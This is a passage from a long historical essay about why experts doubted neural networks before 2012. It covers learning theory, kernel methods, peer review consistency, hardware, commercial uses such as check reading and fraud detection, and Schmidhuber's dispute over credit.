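LeCun also answered the fear that training would get stuck. He said gradient descent was unreliable when the network was small, especially when it was just the right size for the problem. His solution was to make the network much larger than necessary and then restrain the weights, which he said people had learned from SVMs. In his experience, large networks gave very consistent results because many of their minima were equivalent. Two years later, LeCun (2009) showed a slide that described the training problem for large networks as "horrible! (not really, actually)".

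The two theoretical objections reinforced each other. The advice for avoiding getting stuck was to add more weights, but under the overfitting objection, more weights were a risk. Anyone who believed both objections would have chosen a modest network, the kind most likely to perform poorly.

LeCun overstated his case about theory by saying, "When empirical evidence and theory disagree, the theory is wrong." The two didn't disagree, since an error rate of 1.6% is consistent with a bound of 130%. He was more accurate when he said in the same talk that the theory is inadequate if experiments suggest something that nobody can guarantee. He also urged his audience to keep looking for guarantees.

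### Bengio and LeCun's argument against kernels

Bengio tried to answer the theorists with mathematics. In Deep Dojo's history, he recalls trying to prove that the alternatives to neural networks wouldn't work for ambitious problems. The chapter *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI* (Bengio and LeCun, 2007) gives the fullest version of this argument.

Most kernel methods are template matchers, which give most weight to the stored training cases nearest to the new one. This works if the right answer changes slowly from one case to the next, but works badly if the answer changes often, because the method then needs a stored case for every change.

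Letters illustrate the problem. A capital U shares many more pixels with an O in the same place than with the same U moved a few pixels to the side. A template matcher will therefore confuse the two letters unless it has stored a U in roughly every position. If there are ten positions across, ten positions down, ten angles and ten pen thicknesses, covering every combination takes 10,000 templates for one style of one letter. Each further kind of variation multiplies that number.

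Bengio and LeCun's mathematical example is parity, the task of telling whether a string of binary digits contains an odd number of ones. Flipping any single digit changes the answer, so a string's nearest neighbors are always in the opposite class. Bengio and LeCun give a theorem that the number of templates an SVM with a Gaussian kernel (the usual measure of nearness) needs for parity grows exponentially with the length of the string. A shallow model like this has to compute the answer all at once, while a deep model can build it in steps. For strings of 30 digits, of which there are about a billion, a chain of 29 simple logic gates is enough, with each gate combining the running answer with one more digit.

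Bengio and LeCun's argument has gaps, some of which they acknowledged. Their theorems mostly covered the Gaussian kernel and others that rely on nearness. With a lot of work, an expert could design a better kernel for a particular task, such as the virtual SVM, which handled shifted digits quite well. The parity example also shows only that a deep model can represent the answer compactly, not that training will find it. In practice, networks trained by backpropagation also tend to fail on long strings. Nobody could prove that vision or language had the layered structure that suits a deep model, but Bengio and LeCun argued that this was likely because people seem to learn simple concepts first and build on them.

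Even so, this kind of argument had been missing. It gave a specific, testable reason why kernel methods should fall behind as problems became more complicated. NIPS had already published *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines*, by Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux, and *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks*, by Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues (2006), repeated the point there a year later. Reviewers at NIPS were evidently willing to accept theorems about the weaknesses of the leading method.

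Bengio and LeCun also sorted researchers by attitude, an idea they took from Hinton. "Defeatism" meant designing features by hand for each task because no general solution was available. "Denial" meant saying that kernel methods can approximate any function and that bounds guarantee their performance on new data, so nothing else is necessary. LeCun told the Whistler workshop that the field "oscillates between defeatism and denial". This is an opponent's caricature, and neither he nor Bengio named anyone who was in "denial".

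### What guarantees were good for

The theorists also had practical reasons to prefer SVMs. SVM training was repeatable, so other laboratories could check published work. When an SVM failed, the user knew that the optimization had succeeded, so the fault lay with the features, the settings or the data. A neural network could also fail because of unlucky starting weights, a bad step size or the user's inexperience. People even said that only LeCun could get convolutional networks to work. He put the complaint on a slide in 2007 and answered it with the example of Mike O'Neill, who had posted a network for reading digits on a website for programmers.

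Theory also helped to counter false claims. After the hype of the 1980s, when someone claimed that a network had learned something, it was useful to ask as standard how many weights it had and how many training examples, because a network that fits its training data perfectly may have learned nothing. Bengio (2007) told a summer school that learning theory had helped researchers understand generalization and overfitting, then criticized the methods in common use.

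Vapnik thought the theory was valuable because it gave necessary conditions for learning as well as sufficient ones. In his 1999 overview, he argued that any analysis of methods that minimize training error "must be a worst case analysis". The worst case is the model in the class whose training error is the most misleading. Minimizing training error is reliable only if even that model's training error approaches its true error as examples accumulate. But Vapnik didn't treat his bounds as forecasts. When asked in an interview how loose they were, he said he doubted anyone could find a tight bound. In a set of lecture slides, he even listed neural networks beside SVMs among the algorithms that "can generalize in high dimensional spaces".

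Vapnik's objection to networks was partly a matter of taste. *Does Deep Learning Come from the Devil?* (KDnuggets, 2015) reports a talk in which he suggested that ideas come either from God, who is clever, or from the devil, who is not clever and appears as brute force. He acknowledged that deep learning got impressive results but thought it was somewhat like brute force. This view concerns what counts as good science, so the success of 2012 couldn't refute it.

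A simple guarantee also applied to neural networks throughout this period. If 10,000 test images played no part in training or choosing a model, elementary probability gives 95% confidence that the model's true error rate is within 1.4 percentage points of the measured one, however many weights it has. For a network with a measured error rate of 1.6%, this guarantees with the same confidence that the true rate is no more than 3%, while the VC bound guarantees nothing. The test-set guarantee doesn't help a designer choose which model to build, and it weakens when many groups reuse the same test set, as they did with MNIST. But it is rigorous, and skeptics could have used it to prove that a particular network worked.

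The argument over rigor resumed in December 2017, when neural networks were already dominant. Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht won a NIPS award for a ten-year-old paper on kernel methods, and in the acceptance speech Rahimi complained that "Machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). LeCun called this insulting and wrong. He replied that telescopes came before the theory of optics and steam engines before thermodynamics. He compared using only methods that theory can explain to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you lost them somewhere else.

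History provides examples for both sides. In *Is the theory of Deep Learning relevant to applications?*, a CBMM panel discussion at MIT, a speaker argued that electricity took off only after Maxwell had explained it. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a theorist's blog post about the dispute, compares what Rahimi called alchemy to cryptography before it had a proper theory. Guarantees are worth the trouble in cryptography because an attacker will search for the worst case. They matter less for reading handwritten checks, because the customers who write them mostly want the bank to read them.

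Rahimi and Recht were asking for less than LeCun's reply suggests. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), they explained that they wanted rigorous investigation and did not intend "alchemy" as an insult. Rahimi wanted researchers to remove parts of a system one at a time to see what each contributed, and Recht recommended small, simple experiments like those in physics. By this standard, comparing networks and SVMs on growing amounts of data would have been rigorous work in 1998, and a bound of 130% would have added little to it.

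### What later research found

The most famous test of the overfitting objection came a few years after ImageNet. In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues replaced the correct labels in standard image datasets with random ones, so a picture of a dog might be labeled a truck. They then trained ordinary deep networks on the mislabeled images, with the same settings they used with the correct labels.

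The networks learned the random labels almost perfectly. They couldn't predict random labels for new images, because the labels had no relation to the images. But when trained on the true labels, the same kind of network did well on new images.

This confirmed the skeptics' claim that large networks can fit anything, which makes them extremely complex by the standards of VC theory and its successors. But the networks still worked on real data, which the skeptics had not expected. A measure that depends only on what a network could fit has the same value for true labels and random ones, so it can't explain why the network generalizes only when trained on the true ones. *Why Don't Today's Deep Nets Overfit to Their Training Data?*, a commentary in Communications of the ACM, mentions an extreme case in which networks with 50 million weights trained on only 10,000 examples without significant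 overfitting.

The experiment also counts against the fear that training would get stuck in bad local minima. If these were common, training should have run into them on a task as hard as memorizing random labels, but it nearly always got close to zero error.

Part of the explanation may be that true local minima are rare in large networks. Where the slope is zero, the error may curve up or down in each direction, and the point is a minimum only if it curves up in all of them. If a coin toss decided each direction, a point with 100 directions would be a minimum about once in 10^30 cases. The rest would be saddle points, like the one in LeCun's tiny network, from which some direction still leads down. Real directions aren't independent coin tosses, and researchers have constructed networks that do have bad minima. But later theory and experiments mostly agree that very wide networks seldom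 get stuck in them, much as LeCun had said in 2007.

Textbooks taught that as a model grows, its error on new data first falls and then rises because of overfitting. In experiments published in 2019, the error often fell again as the model kept growing, sometimes to below its earlier low point. The error peaks when the model has just enough weights to fit all the training data. At that size there may be only one way to fit every case, including the noise, and that fit can be very contorted. A much larger model has many ways to fit the data, and training tends to find a smooth one with small weights. This agrees well with Bartlett's view that the size of the weights is what matters.

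A careful researcher in the 1990s who enlarged a network and saw the error rise had observed a real effect. It was natural to stop there, because theory predicted that the error would keep rising as networks grew, and larger networks were slow to train.

There is still no agreed theory of why deep networks generalize, although Jackel bet Vapnik a dinner that there would be one by 2000. *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a post from April 2026, describes how Zhang's experiment undermined the older approach. Much later work studies networks with infinitely wide layers. In one version of this limit, training hardly changes the hidden features, and the network becomes a kernel method, a connection similar to one Bengio and LeCun noted in 2007. This version makes the mathematics manageable by removing the learned features that seem to give networks their advantage. Commenters on the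 2026 post discuss another limit, called mean field, in which the features do change, and one argues that it behaves better.

Others think the older ideas need less repair than this suggests. In 2025 Andrew Gordon Wilson of New York University argued that some long-established bounds can explain the behavior of large networks, because those bounds give stronger guarantees for simpler solutions instead of counting everything a model could fit. If Wilson is right, researchers in the 1990s chose the wrong guarantee when they could have used a better one.

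### From "no proof that it works" to "it will not work"

Under a bound of this kind, the error on new data will be close to the error on the training data if the VC dimension is small compared with the number of examples. Large networks don't meet this condition, so the bound doesn't imply that their error on new data will be either high or low.

The necessary conditions make the mistake more tempting. Vapnik's *Complete Statistical Theory of Learning* (2020) states that learning from data is possible "if and only if" the VC dimension is finite, which seems to limit what can work. But ordinary networks have a finite VC dimension, so they meet the condition. The condition also concerns learning when nothing is known about where the data come from. Baum and Haussler likewise showed that a network with too few examples will fail for some sources of data, but these need not include photographs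 or handwriting. People can make the same mistake wherever worst-case theory is the only theory available, including in theoretical arguments about AI risk.

A missing proof can be weak evidence that a method will fail. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30% of the methods that eventually succeed have a useful guarantee early on, compared with 20% of those that fail. Somebody who gave networks a 50% chance of success should then lower it to about 47% on learning that they had no guarantee. The lack of a guarantee would justify writing networks off only if nearly all successful methods had guarantees from the start, which has not been the case in the history of engineering.

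It is harder to say how many experts made this mistake. The main sources are LeCun and Bengio, who were describing their opponents. Vapnik, the obvious candidate, signed a bet in 1995 based on the premise that big networks worked. Convex methods were also easier to use, so a researcher may have chosen an SVM for convenience rather than for its theorems. Machine-learning researchers also readily adopted random forests, which did best in Caruana's 2008 comparison, although their training isn't convex either and the theory behind them was weak.

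The preference for mathematical guarantees probably hurt neural networks most at NIPS, where people read and wrote theorems. It explains much less about computer vision, because vision researchers willingly used features that they had spent years designing by hand and that had no guarantee of working either.

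## Third explanation: peer review, shared habits and available hardware

Computer vision researchers also ignored neural networks, and a taste for theorems doesn't explain why. But they had other things in common with machine learning researchers, including how they chose problems, tested methods, reviewed each other's papers and bought computers. Perhaps each researcher behaved sensibly and both fields still became far too confident that networks had no future.

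### Does commitment to a method decide which tests count?

Dotan and Milli (2020), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, make the most ambitious version of this argument. They start from the observation that researchers commit themselves to a type of model, such as neural networks or SVMs, usually after some great success convinces them that it will do well on many other problems. The argument then goes roughly like this:

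1. Commitment affects which problems people choose. They work on tasks where their favorite type of model is weak, even if another type already does well there.
2. It limits the solutions they consider. When the model fails, they adjust its settings or blame a shortage of data or computing power before they try a different type.
3. It determines what they build. They collect the data, write the software and buy the hardware that their type of model needs, which makes the same choice easier for the next person.
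4. It therefore affects which tests they accept. One type may do better with little data and another with a lot, so anyone who compares them must first decide how much data a fair test should include. People committed to different types will disagree about that.

Dotan and Milli conclude that no neutral comparison exists. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn had made a similar claim about rival scientific theories. He thought their supporters differ in their standards, in what they mean by key terms and even in what they observe. Dotan and Milli's view relies only on the difference in standards, so it is easier to defend than Kuhn's.

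They wrote mainly about how deep learning remained dominant after 2012, but their argument also applies to the years before. Researchers who test methods on a few thousand examples will favor SVMs and see little need for bigger tests. Fei-Fei Li remembers that before ImageNet "people did not believe in data", as Understanding AI reports. Jia Deng, the lead author of the 2009 ImageNet paper, says skeptics asked why anyone would attempt thousands of object categories when no system could recognize even one well. The established vision benchmark, PASCAL VOC, had 20 classes and fewer than 20,000 images in 2010.

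In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2025) followed the careers of more than 5,000 scientists who had been active at the top machine-learning conferences in the decade before the 2012 ImageNet contest. Those who had been successful or belonged to established teams were slower to adapt to deep learning. Researchers who stayed close to their earlier work published more papers, but after 2012 their work had less impact. These correlations come from the years after the contest, so they don't show what anyone believed in 1998. They do suggest that sticking with a familiar method helped researchers publish more even when it was a poor scientific choice.

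The claim that no neutral comparison exists is harder to accept. If it were true, vision researchers could have kept dismissing networks after 2012 by saying that ImageNet unfairly favored methods that need huge amounts of data. Most instead accepted the result, which came from a benchmark that vision researchers had built and that SVM-based entries had won twice.

Computer vision researchers first argued about whether the 2012 ImageNet result would carry over to object detection. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) tested this on PASCAL VOC in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*. Jitendra Malik, a former skeptic, was one of the paper's four authors.

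Their system picked out about 2,000 regions of each photograph, used a convolutional network to compute 4,096 features for each region, and gave those features to an SVM. An earlier system had chosen regions in the same way and also used an SVM, but with features that experts had designed. On a standard measure of how well a system finds objects without false alarms, the new system scored 50.2% and the old one 35.1%. Correcting the position of the boxes around objects raised the new system's score to 53.7%.

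Few comparisons could be much fairer. Dotan and Milli could reply that the result still depended on treating a huge amount of outside data as fair, since PASCAL VOC was too small to train the network from scratch and it had first trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. But both sides agreed on what counted as success. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson describes a "stigma" around deep learning and says that minds started to change only after striking results on a benchmark people broadly understood.

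Dotan and Milli's argument therefore explains why a large enough test came so late better than it explains how researchers judged the result. A weaker version of their claim is also well supported. *Position* (2026), an essay on how machine-learning researchers judge each other's work, cites research showing that which model wins often depends more on the test set chosen than on the models themselves.

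### New methods that start out worse

Researchers who agree on a fair test can still use it too early. Hervé Bourlard argued this about speech recognition in a conference talk, *Towards increasing speech recognition error rates* (Bourlard, 1995), and Bourlard, Hermansky and Morgan (1996) published a journal article under the same title. People had been tuning the leading speech systems for years, so the field was in effect "optimizing for a local minimum in the space of all possible techniques". Almost any really new approach would at first make more errors than the standard one, so a field that accepted only work that lowered error rates would reject the ideas it needed.

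Bourlard gave examples of changes that eventually improved speech recognition but made it worse at first. One raised the error rate to 130%. An error rate can exceed 100% because it counts added words as well as wrong and missing ones. If someone says ten words and the system writes down thirteen wrong ones, it has made ten substitutions and three additions, which is an error rate of 130%.

Suppose the standard system started with an error rate of 30% and ten years of tuning reduced it to 10%. A new method that starts at 20% makes twice as many errors as the standard system does now, but far fewer than it did at the same stage. A reviewer who compares the two current error rates will reject the new method. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) discusses sociological work by Koch and Peterson on how this affects careers. If only record accuracy earns a prestigious publication, the safest choice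 is to keep making small improvements to methods that already work.

This describes vision in the 2000s well, since researchers there had spent years refining hand-designed features. It fits machine learning less well. Researchers had tuned neural networks on the postal digits for years, but in 1995 the new SVM did slightly better almost immediately. So a new approach does not have to start out worse, and researchers who had just seen one succeed may have had less patience with methods that still needed work.

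The danger of Bourlard's argument is that it can excuse any bad idea. Most methods that raise the error rate are simply worse. To find the exceptions, researchers need to know how a method improves with more effort, data or computing power, as well as how well it performs now. Speech researchers did some of this work. In *Reducing errors by increasing the error rate*, Morgan, Ellis and colleagues used a neural network to recognize speech in news broadcasts and studied how the size of the network and the size of the training set interact.

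### Computers built for something else

Hinton mentioned slow computers partly to explain why the experts' low opinion of networks had been understandable. Hooker (2020), however, argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that research ideas sometimes win because they suit the hardware and software that happen to be available, even if other ideas are just as good. The long neglect of deep networks is perhaps her most important example.

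Most of the computation in a neural network is multiplication. A layer of 1,000 units with 1,000 inputs each requires a million multiplications, none of which depends on the result of another. Ordinary processors in the 1990s did these largely one after another and lost time moving numbers to and from memory. Graphics chips, developed for video games and animation, do many of them at once. Hooker reports that a 2012 Google project used 16,000 processor cores to learn to recognize cats, and that a project a year later did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

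Engineers had built special chips for neural networks in the 1990s, but demand was too low to cover the cost. Ordinary processors were also improving so fast that a special chip could soon lose its advantage. Software was another obstacle. AI students learned LISP and Prolog, programming languages suited to logic but awkward for networks, so most network researchers programmed in lower-level languages. Better tools for networks appeared only in the 2000s.

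LISP and Prolog help explain why symbolic AI was popular for so long, but they don't explain the success of SVMs, which needed neither. SVMs ran on the same processors as neural networks, and graphics chips can also compute their dot products quickly. The main hardware advantage of SVMs was that they needed less computing on the small datasets of the time.

Hooker also goes too far when she writes that networks with several layers couldn't be trained on ordinary processors. Bell Labs had a five-layer network for recognizing digits by the mid-1990s, and banks were using its networks commercially. She also cites researchers who used graphics chips for neural networks in 2004 and 2006. So for the last third of the period, ordinary shops sold suitable chips, but few people thought of using them for neural networks or wanted to.

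Still, the hardware argument partly excuses the experts. They could have predicted faster processors in 1998, but they could hardly have foreseen that video game players would pay for the development of chips nearly ideal for neural networks. Hooker admits that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware, and nobody has tried to find out for most of the ideas researchers dropped in those years.

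### When only five laboratories can do it

Many researchers tried neural networks but couldn't get them to work. One French vision researcher told Cardon and colleagues that only about five laboratories in the world knew how to train them, and that the researcher's own was not one of them. The vision researcher Roy Davies says in Computer Vision News (2018) that the networks of the 1990s "weren't reliable", that nobody knew how they reached their answers, and that people gradually went back to conventional methods. Simard and colleagues wanted to dispel this "arcane black magic" in 2003.

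Simard and colleagues described how programming mistakes could also cause failure, and these were harder to notice than poor starting weights. A network can often learn despite a bug in its code, so it may still give reasonable results. A researcher who gets 3% errors where an expert would get 1% sees no sign of a bug and may conclude that networks are mediocre.

Their simple remedy was to change an input or a weight very slightly, measure how much the output changes, and compare this with the change that backpropagation implies. If the two don't match to about ten decimal places, the program has a mistake. This test could save beginners weeks of confusion, but those outside the few expert laboratories often had nobody to teach them.

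How much should a failed attempt count against a method like this? Suppose a researcher in 1998 thinks it equally likely that networks are promising and that they are a dead end. Suppose also that a newcomer fails 80% of the time if networks are promising and 95% of the time if they are not. These figures are invented, but they show how lopsided the evidence is:

- After one failure, the probability that networks are promising falls from 50% to 46%.
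- After one success, it rises from 50% to 80%.

As evidence about neural networks, one success cancels out about eight failures, but many researchers seem to have given failures more weight than successes. They blamed their own failures on the networks and credited other people's successes to the people themselves, as in the remark that only LeCun could get convolutional networks to work.

Their attitude was partly reasonable, because when only a method's inventors can make it work, they have usually made a mistake or fooled themselves. But that was an unlikely explanation for a system that was reading millions of checks for banks. It was sensible to avoid networks in 1998 because they required rare expertise, but this gave little reason to think they would never become easier to use.

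Neural networks became easier to train quite quickly. Girshick and colleagues used a free program from Berkeley to train their own version of the network that had won ImageNet. Its error rate was 2.2 percentage points higher than the original's, which they attributed to simplifications in the training. Much of the skill that had looked like a personal gift could evidently be written into software.

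### Were the rejections bias or bad luck?

Supporters of neural networks blame peer review for much of their trouble, and the rejections they remember did happen. But peer review also involves a great deal of luck. To measure how much, the organizers of NIPS (NeurIPS since 2018) sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees in 2014 and 2021. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) analyzed the first experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reported the second.

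| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two full sets of reviews | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected if both had decided at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The committees did better than chance, but not by a huge margin. A paper that one committee accepted had only about an even chance of being accepted by the other. Some of this disagreement was trivial. When NeurIPS asked the senior reviewers about the 2021 papers that had split the committees, they called the paper borderline in 48% of their answers. Some disagreement may be unavoidable, since even co-authors disagreed about a third of the time when they ranked their joint papers.

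These results make individual rejections very weak evidence of prejudice. A group that submitted only papers good enough for one committee to accept should still expect another to reject about half of them. Both experiments came after neural networks had returned to fashion, so they don't directly measure reviewing in 2000. But the conference grew more than fivefold between the two experiments, and the figures barely changed. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, estimates from public review scores that two committees would also disagree on 20 to 25% of papers at ICLR, a newer conference. Reviewers at NIPS in 2000 were probably not much more consistent.

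Luck can't explain why a whole subject does badly year after year, though, because it affects papers on SVMs just as much. It might explain a single bad year, and so may account for the organizers' remark about titles in 2000. If 50 papers had "neural networks" in their titles and the normal acceptance rate was 30%, luck alone could easily move their rate 13 percentage points in either direction.

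The experiments also could not have detected a prejudice that everyone shared. As Cortes and Lawrence put it, "Consistency does not imply correctness". If every reviewer rejected all papers on neural networks, the two committees would agree perfectly about those papers.

Even a weak prejudice, if reviewers shared it, could greatly reduce the number of neural network papers accepted. Cortes and Lawrence found that, after correcting for reviewers who were generally harsh or generous, about half of the variation in scores reflected a paper's quality as all reviewers saw it, and half reflected the individual reviewer's opinion. If every reviewer took half a point off papers about networks, on a scale of one to ten, no single review would look unfair, but the acceptance rate for those papers would fall from 23% to about 13%. This calculation uses Cortes and Lawrence's estimates, with three reviewers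 per paper, and assumes that scores follow a bell curve. The drop is large because averaging three scores partly cancels out reviewers' individual differences but not a deduction they all make.

Reviewers could also have disadvantaged neural networks without disliking them, by asking for something new. The vision researcher who remembered the five laboratories also describes LeCun, as a visiting professor, telling colleagues that his ten-layer network did as well as their SVMs. They asked what was new about it. Reviewers normally ask this, but the question works against an old method that mainly needs more data.

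Bao and colleagues review studies that found that grant panels tend to mark down novel proposals, while journals have tended to favor novel papers. Reviewers saw neural networks as a technique from the 1980s, so this difference may help explain why supporters of networks complain more about papers than about grants.

The randomness of reviewing may even have helped neural networks. Cortes and Lawrence point out that varied decisions can stop reviewers from consistently rejecting a particular type of paper. An unpopular paper that fails at one conference may get kinder reviewers at the next, as LeCun's scene-parsing paper did in 2012. If reviewers had agreed more closely in those years, neural networks might have disappeared from the main conferences.

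Cortes and Lawrence also counted the citations the 2014 papers had received after seven years. Reviewers' scores had no significant correlation with citations among the accepted papers, but higher scores went with more citations among 680 rejected papers that had appeared elsewhere. Reviewers were fairly good at spotting weak papers but poor at identifying influential ones, so a subject's acceptance rate was not a good guide to its future.

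### How many independent judgments were there?

Outsiders probably believed that neural networks were finished mainly because so many experts agreed that they were. How much weight that agreement deserved depends on whether the experts had formed their opinions independently.

Suppose an outsider thinks neural networks are equally likely to succeed or fail, then hears ten experts say they will fail. Each expert has a 60% chance of being right. If the experts judged independently, each opinion multiplies the odds of failure by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so ten opinions raise the odds to about 58 to 1, a probability of 98%. If one expert worked it out and the other nine repeated the conclusion, the outsider hears the same ten statements, but the odds are only 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%.

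Real experts are somewhere in between. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of r, then averaging the estimates of n experts is only as accurate as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, which is not especially high, ten experts are worth about 3.6 independent ones and a thousand are worth about five. However many more people the outsider asks, the number never exceeds 1/r, which here is also five.

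Nobody measured this correlation for opinions about neural networks, but it was probably substantial, because researchers tested methods on the same few datasets, read the same textbooks and used similar computers. Many of their failed attempts probably had the same causes, so ten failures were much weaker evidence than ten independent failures would have been. Reviewers also influence one another directly. Research at a language-processing conference, cited by Huang, found that reviewers' final scores depended on how far their first scores were from their colleagues'.

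The agreement between machine-learning and vision researchers still carried some extra weight, because the two fields had different reasons for doubting neural networks. Machine-learning researchers worried about theory and were impressed by SVMs, while vision researchers mainly wanted results on realistic photographs. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio, who defended neural networks, did not form their views independently either, since they worked closely together and belonged to the same CIFAR program.

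An outsider in 2005 would therefore have learned little by polling another hundred researchers. They would have learned more by paying a few capable newcomers to spend six months in one of the five laboratories, then go home and try to train a network on a problem of their own.

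## The objection that the neglect is exaggerated

All three explanations so far assume that experts made a large mistake. Critics think the neglect was milder and more local, and that people remember it mainly because the outsiders won. By 2005, for example, banks had been using neural networks for about a decade to read checks and detect stolen credit cards.

### Checks, credit cards and handwriting

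Banks wanted a check reader to read at least half of their checks with less than 1% error and leave the rest to human operators. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) described a system built around a convolutional network that read 82% of 646 machine-printed business checks correctly, got 1% wrong and passed 17% to people. The team's previous system had read only 68% correctly, with the same error rate. Several American banks began using the new system in NCR's machines in June 1996.

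The share of American checks these machines read is harder to estimate, because the figures all seem to come from LeCun and his colleagues. In 1998 they put the volume at several million checks a day, although in their introduction they wrote millions a month. According to the Federal Reserve's *Recent Payment Trends in the United States* (2007), Americans wrote 49.5 billion checks in 1995 and 41.9 billion in 2000. If "several million" meant five million a day, the share in 1998 was about 4%.

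LeCun, Bengio and Hinton wrote in *Deep learning* (2015) that the system was reading over 10% of all checks by the late 1990s, though that date is probably a little early. LeCun gives 10 to 20% for the early 2000s in *Biographical Sketch*. The easiest figure to believe is 10%, which in 2000 would have been about 11.5 million checks a day, only about double the 1998 volume. Reading 20% would have meant more than 20 million a day. Even 4% of all checks was well over a billion a year.

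Neural networks may have been even more widespread in credit card fraud detection. Robert Hecht-Nielsen and Todd Gutschow founded HNC Software in 1986 to find commercial uses for them. An executive told investors in Fair Isaac's *HNC Software Webcast* (2002) that in 1992 HNC "stumbled upon the idea" of detecting card fraud and built a product called Falcon. Falcon compares each purchase with the cardholder's usual behavior and gives the bank a fraud score before the bank approves the payment.

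In 2001 HNC Software had nine of the ten largest American card issuers as customers, according to its annual report to regulators, *Form 10-K* (2001). Some of them may have bought products other than Falcon. An article in the trade newspaper CU Times, *major vendor now bids to throw neural net over money launderers* (2001), put HNC's share of American credit card transactions at 85%. That number probably came from the company, but the annual report makes a very large share plausible. About 9,000 banks were still using Falcon in December 2012, according to the Star Tribune's *New frontiers of fraud detection at Fair Isaac* (2012).

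Falcon was only partly a neural network. HNC Software's *Form 10-K* (1999) lists customer profiles, ordinary statistical models and hand-written rules among the company's core techniques. But in June 2012, three months before the ImageNet result, HNC's successor, FICO, promoted Falcon's "powerful neural network analytics" in a press release about a Swiss card company (FICO, 2012). In 2000, having "neural network" in a paper's title had been associated with rejection at NIPS.

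Neural networks were common in handwriting recognition too. In 1998 LeCun and colleagues wrote that a large proportion of commercial programs for reading printed or written characters used networks trained by backpropagation. They also built a recognizer for pen computers that misread 3.2% of handwritten lower-case words when using a dictionary of 25,461 words. Microsoft later released several products of this kind based on convolutional networks.

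A bank loses money when a machine misreads a check, so years of commercial use are good evidence that these networks worked. They are weaker evidence of what networks would do next, because card fraud is closer to the noisy statistical problems for which Hinton himself thought other methods were sensible, and digits are among the simplest images. Some experts knew about these successes but assumed networks could do little more. One reader of Understanding AI, who had spent more than 30 years on symbolic AI, admitted having thought neural networks could do nothing beyond character recognition.

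The commercial record is therefore a weaker defense of the experts than it seems. It shows that people had not given up on neural networks, but it also means that researchers who dismissed networks in 2000 could not call the method commercially unproven, because it was already earning money on a national scale.

### Separate journals and separate purposes

Neural network researchers also kept their own specialist journals, including *Neural Computation* and *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks*, and a workshop that met every year from 1986 in Snowbird, Utah. LeCun became the workshop's general chair in 1997 and ran it during the years when he worked mainly on image compression. Schmidhuber's *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2007) cites new ways to train recurrent networks that *Neural Computation* published as late as 2007.

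Specialist journals sustain research on a subject when researchers at larger conferences lose interest, but they also make the subject easier for everyone else to ignore. A vision researcher had little reason to read *Neural Computation*, so hundreds of good papers there could have had almost no effect on opinion at a vision conference.

Psychologists had a different reason to keep using networks. The historian Thomas Haigh explains in Communications of the ACM that when AI researchers narrowed their field to symbolic methods, they left room for cognitive science, which tries to model how people think. Rumelhart, the first author of the 1986 backpropagation paper, worked in Stanford's psychology department. In 2004 the psychologists Timothy Rogers and James McClelland published a book in which networks trained by backpropagation imitate how children learn to tell kinds of animals and plants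 apart, and how some patients with dementia lose those distinctions.

Psychologists used neural networks to model children's minds, and nobody had proposed the SVM for that purpose, so it hardly mattered to them whether an SVM read digits more accurately. They could keep using networks without disagreeing with the machine-learning researchers who had dropped them. Their continued use shows that networks still had a place in psychology, but not that psychologists expected them to succeed at image recognition.

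### Schmidhuber's version of the history

Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose laboratory in Lugano won several image contests before the 2012 ImageNet result, is the sharpest critic of the familiar story. In *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, he describes LeCun, Bengio and Hinton as three CIFAR-funded collaborators who "heavily cite each other" and fail to credit people who started the field half a century earlier. The three men call themselves the "conspiracy". Schmidhuber thinks machine learning should follow the custom in mathematics, where anyone who reinvents something and later learns of the original has to say so.

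Schmidhuber's own account, *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), is much longer and gives far more room to work outside North America. It traces the subject back to Alexey Ivakhnenko, who was training networks with several layers in Soviet Ukraine in the 1960s. Schmidhuber's part begins with his 1990 thesis in Munich on identifying which earlier events are responsible for a recurrent network's present error.

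The best-known result of that line of work is long short-term memory, or LSTM, which Sepp Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published in *Neural Computation* in 1997. LSTM deals with a problem that recurrent networks share with deep ones. The error signal shrinks or grows as it travels backward, and in a recurrent network it has to pass through every step of the sequence. Over 100 steps, a signal multiplied by 0.9 each time falls to less than 0.003% of its original size, and one multiplied by 1.1 grows to almost 14,000 times its original size, so in both cases the network learns nothing useful.

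An LSTM network contains memory cells, each connected to itself with a weight of exactly 1. Multiplying a signal by 1 leaves it unchanged, even after a hundred repetitions. Other units, called gates, learn when to let new information into the cell and when to let the cell affect the rest of the network. A version from 2000 added a gate that can clear the cell. By 2015, leading systems for speech recognition and translation used LSTM or close variants.

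Long short-term memory (LSTM) is a strong example for Schmidhuber's case. It is one of the most useful ideas in deep learning, and it appeared in Europe in 1997, in the middle of the supposed dark age. LeCun and colleagues date the revival to 2006 and credit it to CIFAR's group.

But their review is less one-sided than his critique suggests. They credit LSTM as the first proposal to give a network an explicit memory, and they write that several groups discovered backpropagation independently in the 1970s and 1980s. They also list uses of convolutional networks from the early 2000s onward, including finding faces and pedestrians and tracing structures in biological images. Schmidhuber can fairly complain about their emphasis and about who gets the most credit for the revival, but he also has a stake in the argument, since the fuller history gives him a much bigger part.

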